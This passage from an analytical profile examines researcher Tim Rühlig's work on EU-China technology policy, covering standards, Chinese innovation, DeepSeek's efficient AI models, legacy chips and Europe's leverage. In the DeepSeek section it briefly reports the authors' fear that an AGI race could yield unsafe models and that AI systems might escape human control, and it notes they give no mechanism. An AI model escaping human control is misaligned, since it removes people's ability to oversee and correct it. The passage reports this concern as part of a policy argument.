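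The EU and the United States had just set a precedent for the supply-chain remedy by agreeing on a common approach to the international standards for charging heavy electric vehicles. Rühlig expected the agreement to help those standards compete with "Super-Chaoji", which China and Japan were developing together.

The security argument is less settled. Rühlig reports the view that whoever develops a technology can exploit its flaws, and the opposite view that standardisation works like international peer review and makes flaws hard to hide, but he does not choose between them. He only needs to show that standards affect security one way or the other, but a government would need to know which effect is larger before sending more officials to the committees.

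Those officials also raise what Rühlig calls a dilemma. The private system of standard-setting benefits Europe and the United States, and too much state interference would make it more like China's. He approves of the US government's decision to withdraw an order that could have deterred companies from working on standards alongside sanctioned Chinese firms. Yet several of his remedies need more public money and more civil servants, and he does not say how much state involvement would be too much.

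In 2021, Rühlig took China's low adoption of international standards as a sign that it joined the standards bodies out of a desire for power. He was more careful in the testimony, where he offered a second explanation for the low adoption, that Chinese standards officials may prefer to write their own standards because this creates more work and protects jobs. That would better fit the divided party-state described in his thesis.

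### Why China innovates

Whether Western controls can slow China down depends on where its technology comes from. Rühlig dealt with this in a DGAP paper, *The Sources of China's Innovativeness* (2023), and in a shorter article, *China's technological power* (2024). He rejects both the old belief that an authoritarian state cannot innovate and the newer fear that nothing can stop China. He accepts that China has gained a great deal by stealing intellectual property, but theft cannot explain why it has overtaken the West in some fields. In the 2024 article, he names five conditions that do more to explain it:

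- **A partly protected market.** China's internet controls keep foreign competitors out but let ideas in. In 2016 an official of the Ministry of State Security told Rühlig that about 90 per cent of users knew how to get around the controls and only about 10 per cent regularly did so.
- **Learning from the West.** Engineers who return from abroad bring back expertise and experience of how innovative companies work.
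- **Acquiring know-how.** China has bought foreign companies, demanded technology in return for market access, and used espionage.
- **Guidance from the party-state.** Five-Year Plans signal priorities, and state-controlled banks lend accordingly. One bank manager told Rühlig that if local party officials steer a loan, they answer for its failure. Banks therefore finance many projects that fail and some that succeed, so China competes on scale and not on efficiency.
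- **Competition.** Companies compete for customers, and local officials compete for promotion by helping the companies in their area.

Each of these conditions was under strain when he wrote. China had tightened its rules on data and put science policy under a new party commission, and its campaign against companies such as Alibaba had unsettled entrepreneurs. Western governments were restricting exports, investment and research cooperation. Rühlig concludes that China is "neither doomed to fail nor inevitably successful". In 2023 he thought the lack of advanced chips would restrict China's chances of developing generative AI, but by late 2026 Chinese companies were making the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and trailed the leading American models by some months.

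Cao, in *Innovation in China*, emphasises foreign connections more. He credits China's efforts to improve its own science, but also the globalisation of research, which gave Chinese scientists foreign partners, sent students abroad and brought foreign investment into Chinese research. Rühlig includes most of this. Three of his five conditions concern absorbing foreign knowledge, which is hard to reconcile with his warning that Western governments overestimate what they can achieve by cutting China off. He would reply that Chinese companies can now innovate on their own. This is plausible, but we cannot tell from a list of conditions how much each contributes, and he does not compare China with a country that lacked one of them.

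The state's importance is uncertain for the same reason. In his June 2023 testimony, Rühlig called the party-state central to all five features he listed. Four months later, he described private companies as the driving force of China's digital advance and their founders' decisions as the most important cause of their success, though he added that none could have flourished without the party-state's support. The two statements are compatible, but they suggest different policies. Europe should concentrate on subsidies and unfair competition if the state matters most, but if entrepreneurs do, Xi's tighter control may harm Chinese innovation more than anything Europe does.

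### Making Europe indispensable

The consortium's third report, Rühlig's *Reverse Dependency* (2024), starts from the premise that if decoupling is too expensive, Europe will remain dependent on China to some extent, however carefully it reduces its risks. It argues that Europe should also make sure that China needs European technology, which Kleinhans and Rühlig call "strategic entanglement". China would then hesitate to act against Europe's core interests because it would have something to lose.

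The researchers began with Chinese-language sources that identify China's own technological weaknesses. They compared these with European strengths in 12 narrow fields, using evidence such as publications, patents, procurement data and engineers' judgement. They found only one hard chokepoint, lithography, which is the step in chipmaking that prints circuit patterns onto silicon. European industry, led by the Dutch company ASML, has a monopoly on the most advanced machines and shares the market for older ones with Japan.

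The report distinguishes four levels of ambition for Europe. The lowest is to keep China from obtaining technology with military uses. The second is the "ability to deny", where Europe could do serious harm by withdrawing its technology. The third is the "ability to act", a lead large enough to influence how a technology develops. The highest is curtailment, which would limit China's economic and technological development in general and is feasible only in lithography.

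A technological strength also gives Europe little leverage if China can easily find a substitute, or if exploiting that strength would do too much damage elsewhere. European companies lead in several kinds of car chip, and an electric car needs two or three times as many chips as a petrol car. Philips and Siemens are among the world's leading makers of medical equipment, but withholding hospital scanners would be hard to defend ethically.

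The obvious objection is that economic ties did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine. Kleinhans and Rühlig concede that high costs do not guarantee deterrence, so they also want Europe to reduce its own dependence. They answer that Russia acted irrationally, that this does not prove China would, and that the Communist Party still needs growth to justify its rule. But they also cite research that decoupling was costlier for Russia before the war than it would be for China now. Since the larger cost did not deter Russia, the smaller one may not deter China. Rühlig's earlier work on Hong Kong adds to this doubt. He argues that Beijing put control before economic advantage there because national unity was at stake, and a conflict serious enough to test Europe's leverage might well involve national unity too.

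European policy has since become more protective. Arcesati (2026), in *EU*, a chapter of that year's report by the European Think-tank Network on China, describes the exclusion of Chinese entities from large parts of the EU's research programme and closer scrutiny of Chinese investment in high technology. These measures protect European knowledge, but they may cut some of the ties that would make China depend on Europe. Rühlig returned to the question of leverage in 2026, after joining the EUISS.

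### Advisory work and the secondment

Rühlig also joined the management committee of the China in Europe Research Network (CHERN), an EU-funded association of researchers, in 2019, and chaired its working group on high technology and innovation. CHERN supported all three Digital Power China reports and paid for two workshops that contributed to the third. According to the biography that DGAP supplied for the 2023 hearing, he was an observer in the Commission's high-level body on standardisation.

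Little is public about his nine months as "China fellow" at I.D.E.A., the Commission president's advisory hub. DGAP gives his title and dates but does not describe his tasks. The Commission published its first package of economic security measures in January 2024, while he was there, but it had launched the underlying strategy before he arrived, and von der Leyen had endorsed de-risking even earlier. The timing is therefore not evidence that he influenced the package or the strategy. *Reverse Dependency*, published in May 2024 during the secondment, identifies him only as a DGAP researcher and criticises current de-risking policy for neglecting how much dependence will remain.

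## AI, chips and leverage over China: the work at the EUISS

In January 2025, four months after Rühlig joined the EUISS, the Chinese start-up DeepSeek released its R1 AI model. DeepSeek said R1 performed as well as the leading American models, at a much lower cost and with far less computing power. This was a shock because US export controls had cut Chinese companies off from the most advanced chips. Until then Rühlig had mostly left AI to colleagues such as Fischione, who co-wrote the AI chapter of DGAP's 2024 report on reverse dependencies. His fullest statement on AI is a four-page July 2025 brief on DeepSeek, written with his colleague Clotilde Bômont.

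### DeepSeek and the spread of AI

Bômont and Rühlig (2025), in *Challenging US dominance*, argue that export controls can slow a country down and still push its engineers to use computing power more efficiently. DeepSeek was short of computing power, so it worked to reduce the computation its model needed, partly through a method called "mixture of experts". An ordinary model sends every piece of text through its whole network. A mixture-of-experts model divides much of the network into smaller parts, the "experts", and a router picks only a few of them for each piece of text. In the brief's simplified diagram, the router picks two of 16 experts in each layer. The model can therefore be very large, although each answer takes only a fraction of the calculation that an ordinary model of the same size would need.

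They do not present this as Chinese self-sufficiency, because DeepSeek used Nvidia chips and built on research by Meta and others. They think it would have failed without those chips and that research. The effect of the controls is harder to establish. Mixture of experts is older than the controls, and companies with plenty of chips use it too, so DeepSeek might have chosen it anyway.

R1 is also an open-weight model, which companies may adapt and use commercially, although DeepSeek did not release its full training data and code. Bômont and Rühlig expected this to help companies that could not afford to train such a model. Many tasks, such as transcription or monitoring machinery, need only a model that is "good enough". They linked this to what they call the pluralisation of AI, in which more companies and countries develop it in more ways. The Gulf states were planning huge data centres,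 India wanted its own models, and Japan and South Korea were strong in hardware and industrial uses.

They also saw dangers, one being that DeepSeek's terms allowed it to store users' data in China, where it would be subject to the intelligence law that had worried Rühlig about Huawei. South Korea's data protection authority reported that the personal information of more than a million people had gone to China without their consent. The online version also avoided subjects such as the Tiananmen massacre. Bômont and Rühlig write that this censorship applied only online, but that the model itself probably reflects the authoritarian setting in which DeepSeek built it. A European company that runs R1 on its own servers therefore avoids the censorship, but perhaps not the influence of that setting.

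They were most concerned by DeepSeek's ambition to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that approaches or exceeds human cognitive abilities. They feared that progress towards it would intensify the race between the United States and China and lead to unsafe models, and that AI systems might even escape human control. They therefore argued that AI urgently needed robust multilateral governance. They made this argument in one short paragraph, without explaining how a system might escape control, which body should set the rules or why Washington and Beijing would accept them. They also did not discuss how such governance would fit with the pluralisation they welcomed. Rules are harder to agree on when more countries build advanced AI, and no government can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded.

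Bômont and Rühlig advised the EU to keep enforcing strict ethical and security standards, including on foreign models, and to pay more attention to efficiency, which they thought the Commission's AI plan of April 2025 overlooked. European manufacturers were reluctant to adopt AI because a better model often appeared before they had finished installing the last one. Bômont and Rühlig expected good-enough models to ease this problem and wanted the EU to support industrial experiments with such models.

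The brief's emphasis on efficiency has held up well. The research group Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score had been falling about 13-fold a year, and Chinese open-weight models have stayed close behind the leading American ones. But American models have become cheaper too, and the strongest are still American, so efficiency has not removed the advantage of having more chips.

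US chip policy has since changed direction more than once. *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that the Trump administration approved sales to China of the H200, Nvidia's second most powerful AI processor, but that Beijing discouraged companies from buying American chips unless they had to. It also cites a projection that Chinese suppliers would hold half of the country's AI chip market in 2026. This fits Bômont and Rühlig's prediction that looser controls would not change China's course.

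Chinese developers still want the American chips and have used them in data centres abroad. Since 19 November 2026 the United States has required licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. *The Business Times* reported that month, citing unnamed sources, that the Chinese developer Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it lost this access entirely.

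Rühlig was more sceptical about China's chips than about its AI models. In an article published by 30 April 2026, he told DW, the German broadcaster, that China faced a "brick wall" of technological limits and US sanctions. The EUISS quotes him as saying that it might need "a decade or so" to catch up. Both judgements can be true because a company can make up for weaker chips with better software, or rent foreign chips.

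Other evidence on chips mostly supports him. Lee (2026), in *Can China's chip ambitions reshape the global tech landscape?*, reports that the most advanced chip made in China in late 2025 performed like the chip in a three-year-old flagship phone. The main obstacle is ASML's monopoly on extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, the most advanced kind. Low, Turner and Dean (2026), in *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, use ASML's history as a guide and expect China to make EUV machines on a commercial scale in the late 2030s, rather later than Rühlig's estimate of a decade.

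In *Peking erzielt Durchbruch im Feldzug gegen Europas Chip-Vormacht*, Vogel (2026) reports decisive Chinese successes in copying ASML's technology. Even if he is right, a machine that works in a laboratory still needs further development before a factory can run it all day. The title of Gilli, Gilli and colleagues' *ASML's Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography and the Limits of Reverse Engineering in China* (2026) also points to obstacles.

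### AI standards

Rühlig has touched on AI standards, for example when he proposed human rights as a criterion for standards in fields such as AI, but his known publications do not include a study of them. *China's approach to AI standardisation* (Zhu, 2024) cites his 2020 study for the Böll Foundation as evidence that states increasingly treat standards as a field of economic rivalry.

Zhu calls the Chinese approach "enterprise-led and state-guided". Companies and research institutes draft the national AI standards in committees run by an institute under the industry ministry. The state has also picked 23 leading companies to open their tools and computing power to smaller ones. As the smaller companies come to depend on these tools, the leaders' specifications can become de facto standards.

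This is close to the "state-centric" system that Rühlig described in 2021, although Zhu gives companies a larger role. Zhu's own example, the security standard for generative AI, shows the limits of that role. The standard lists violations of "core socialist values" as the first risk, and its drafters took the list directly from rules issued by seven government departments. Zhu expects ISO and the IEC to lose influence to direct talks between the United States and China and to new multilateral forums, while Rühlig wants to preserve the existing bodies.

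### Older chips

Rühlig's first brief for the EUISS, dated 13 December 2024, returned to the older chips he had discussed with Kleinhans, now often called "legacy" chips (roughly 28 nanometres and above). They make up about three quarters of world demand and are used in cars, medical devices and weapons. China already knows how to make them, so export controls do little to stop it. It held about 30 per cent of the market, compared with the EU's 13 per cent, and accounted for some 40 per cent of the new capacity planned worldwide up to 2030.

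Rühlig (2024), in *Curbing China's legacy chip clout*, disagrees with the many people in Europe who called this overcapacity, meaning that subsidised factories would flood the market with chips nobody needed. Chinese chip factories were running at close to 80 per cent of capacity, about the world average, and China itself still imported most types of chip. Europe needed more chips too. According to the German car industry's association, even with the factories already announced, Europe would be short of at least 8.2 million wafers (the discs from which chips are cut) a year by 2030. Closing most of that gap would take 21 more factories, which Rühlig considers unrealistic. In early 2023 he and Kleinhans had still urged Europe itself to invest in older processes.

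Tariffs are a reasonable answer to overcapacity, but where demand is real they reduce supply and raise prices. Rühlig worries about dependence, so he puts less weight on protection than on helping European producers and paying for new capacity in other countries. He would reserve narrow tariffs for cases where the market is distorted and buyers have another source.

He also wants the EU to assess each type of chip separately. The risk is highest for power MOSFETs, which handle high voltages, because Chinese companies are on course to dominate the supply. Chinese makers of flash memory are also growing, but Europe uses relatively little of it directly, and US controls may hold them back. Microcontrollers, tiny computers that control anything from car parts to hospital equipment, are the safest for now because buyers cannot easily replace one with another. That protects today's suppliers, but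 it would make any later dependence on China hard to escape. Rühlig extended the analysis in *China's legacy chip buildout* (Rühlig, 2025), a longer study for UI, where he is again an associate research fellow.

The argument that there is no real overcapacity depends on accurate forecasts of demand, and the estimate of Europe's shortage comes from an association whose members buy chips and benefit from plentiful supply. Rühlig reports the first signs of a price war and warns that an economic slowdown in China could produce real overcapacity later. European officials have since come to share his concern about dependence. MERICS reports that the Commission and the EU's foreign policy chief put chip imports among the most urgent risks in December 2025. That same month, Chin (2025) described in *China's Strides in Weaponising the Legacy Chips Supply Chain* how older chips had moved to the centre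 of technology politics.

### Russia's dependence on China

In his work on leverage, Rühlig assumes that China will change its behaviour if the consequences of not doing so are serious enough. He and Alessia Caruso looked for evidence of this in China's trade with Russia in *The dependence gap in Russia-China relations*, published on 2 October 2025. China has become economically indispensable to Russia since the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, while China depends much less on Russia. According to an article that the EUISS links to the analysis, Russia has also fallen behind in AI and relies on China.

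According to the EUISS summary, Caruso and Rühlig found that Chinese exports to Russia of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, fell after the Western sanctions of 2022 and 2023, then rose again. They conclude that China has strong geopolitical and ideological reasons to support Russia, but could reduce that support if the consequences for China were more serious.

The recovery in exports matters at least as much as the fall. It may mean that the pressure was too weak or too brief, or that traders found ways around the sanctions. Rühlig told the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* that trade data probably show only part of the flows. In *Putin in Beijing*, Paul (2026) considers China's support increasingly structural rather than tactical. If she is right, a temporary dip in 2022 or 2023 is weak evidence of what Beijing would give up now. She still recommends a sharper mix of incentives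 and costs, which is close to what Rühlig wants.

### A fragile power and Europe's leverage

On 9 March 2026 the EUISS published *China – A fragile power?*, a 50-page paper by Rühlig and Alicia Garcia-Herrero, an economist at the Brussels think tank Bruegel and the French bank Natixis. The two argue that China's economy is weakening and that its leaders now act mainly from vulnerability, which makes China more dangerous to deal with and gives Europe leverage. The paper combines the idea from Rühlig's thesis that vulnerability drives Chinese policy with his later work on dependence.

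China's economy officially grew by 5 per cent in 2025. The researchers project growth of about 3.6 per cent a year for the rest of the decade, 2.4 per cent in the first half of the 2030s and around 1 per cent after that. Ageing is not yet the main cause of the slowdown, because people are still moving to cities, where they produce more. Households save because they have little social security and have lost money on property, which makes up about 80 per cent of their wealth. Public debt has risen from 73 per cent of GDP in 2017 to about 100 per cent. Officially 1.5 per cent of bank loans are bad, but two officials told the researchers that the true figure might be 15 to 20 per cent.

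Some of the private estimates are little more than guesses. One official speculated that youth unemployment might exceed 50 per cent, when the official rate was 16.5. Steven Everts, the EUISS's director, puts the informal estimates above 30 per cent in *Europeans don't need to be afraid of China* (2026). There is little doubt about the direction, and the more serious objection is that slower growth does not make China weaker than Europe. Everts himself says the West can only dream of even the lowest estimates of China's growth, a little under 3 per cent. According to a St Antony's College paper (2025), China's economy is struggling, but Beijing's readiness to use coercion has closed the old gap in power with Europe. Garcia-Herrero and Rühlig largely agree about coercion, and they cite a projection that China's share of world manufacturing will rise from about 30 per cent to 45 per cent by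 2030.

Under their second premise, a weaker economy might produce a harsher foreign policy because the party responds to the slowdown by tightening its control and appealing to nationalism. Control means relying less on foreigners while making them rely more on China, and nationalism makes doing better than the West more important than prosperity. Factories that cannot sell enough at home export their goods cheaply and threaten European industry. In poorer countries, China also gains from the lock-in through technical standards that Rühlig had described in 2021. China has also openly used other countries' dependence on it. It restricted exports of rare earths in April and October 2025, and it blocked exports after the Dutch government intervened in Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker. In his chip brief, Rühlig had warned about the kind of pressure China used in the Nexperia case.

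The timing does not fit this explanation very well. Garcia-Herrero and Rühlig date the visible slowdown to 2022, but China announced its plan for industrial leadership in 2015. They reply that the party acted early because it saw the crisis coming. This is possible, but it makes the claim hard to refute, since policies from before and after the slowdown then count equally as evidence. Their figures for Taiwan are also ambiguous. Chinese military aircraft crossed the median line of the Taiwan Strait on 240 days in 2021, on 313 in 2024 and on 308 in 2025. The number was already high before the slowdown, and it did not rise in 2025. ECFR's *Great changes unseen* offers a different explanation, in which China's leaders put security first because they see the world as a relentless struggle for power. Such leaders would pursue self-reliance even when the economy was doing well.

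The paper also revises the thesis's description of the party-state as divided. Rühlig and Garcia-Herrero contrast Xi's centralised rule with the "multi-centred" system before it, and in doing so concede much of the objection that Rühlig's older interviews were out of date.

Europe's leverage, the third premise, comes mainly from its market. About 15 per cent of China's exports go to the EU, and they are unusually profitable. Before the EU imposed tariffs on Chinese electric cars, the carmaker BYD earned almost €13,000 on each Seal U it sold there, compared with €1,300 in China. Buyers in poorer countries cannot fully replace European ones, and the American market is closing. A party official told the researchers that the EU had enormous economic leverage but did not use it. Technology gives Europe less leverage than it used to. China still needs European lithography and benefits from cooperation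 on quantum sensing and energy-efficient 6G networks, and researchers in Europe co-author about 8 per cent of Chinese publications on AI and related fields. But China's dependence on European car chips and medical AI is disappearing fast.

The Martens Centre (2026) finds European leverage only in a few narrow sectors and expects it to disappear within about a decade. Garcia-Herrero and Rühlig see this as a reason to act soon. The export market may in any case outlast the technological lead.

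Retaliation is a greater difficulty. In *Tech War 2.0*, Teer (2025) shows how China cut its exports of critical minerals in 2025 and forced Washington to bargain over controls it had called non-negotiable. If the United States had to retreat, Europe might have to as well. Garcia-Herrero and Rühlig answer that doing nothing would do more harm. They cite a French government estimate that Chinese competition threatens 68 per cent of German manufacturing in the medium term. But they give no comparable estimate for a trade war, so the reader cannot check the comparison. They also write that China's troubles leave it little room to compromise. That makes threats less likely to work, however much China needs the European market.

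They recommend four things:

- **Protect Europe's strengths.** The EU should support a small number of technologies that China needs, and control their export.
- **Diversify.** It should buy from more countries instead of trying to make everything at home.
- **Prepare for escalation.** The Anti-Coercion Instrument, an EU law in force since December 2023, allows trade restrictions in answer to economic pressure, but nobody had used it by March 2026. A qualified majority of governments must approve its use. Garcia-Herrero and Rühlig would let the Commission go ahead unless a qualified majority objected.
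- **Make limited demands, with a penalty attached.** China could, for example, grant European buyers of rare earths three-year licences instead of one-year ones. It could also stop the transit of European dual-use goods to Russia. If it refused, the EU would freeze its own exports of these goods to China at 2021 levels.

Rühlig has sounded milder in the press. He told Table.Briefings in 2026 that Europe should not "unilaterally pursue a confrontational approach" but seek consultations with Beijing, according to the EUISS. He added that China also depends on Europe, which should defend its interests on that basis. In the paper, too, negotiation comes first, and unilateral measures follow only if it fails. In an interview with the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* after the EU-China summit of July 2025, he had already urged the EU to set minimum conditions for closer cooperation, the EUISS reports.

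He has been particularly impatient with Germany. When the Bundestag set up a committee of experts on dependence on China, he told *Het Financieele Dagblad* that a commission was not the country's most urgent need. The EUISS quotes him as saying, "We have understood the risk." In an *Internationale Politik* article whose title means "Right instinct, wrong tool", he criticised the German government's measures against Chinese overcapacity.

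By October 2026 Germany had gone further and, with France, wanted to give the Commission the power to cut trading partners off from the single market, according to chinaobservers' *The EU's Chinese October* (2026). Garcia-Herrero and Rühlig had written in March that China's leaders were betting Europe would never use its market in this way. The power was still only a proposal, so China had not yet had to respond to its use.
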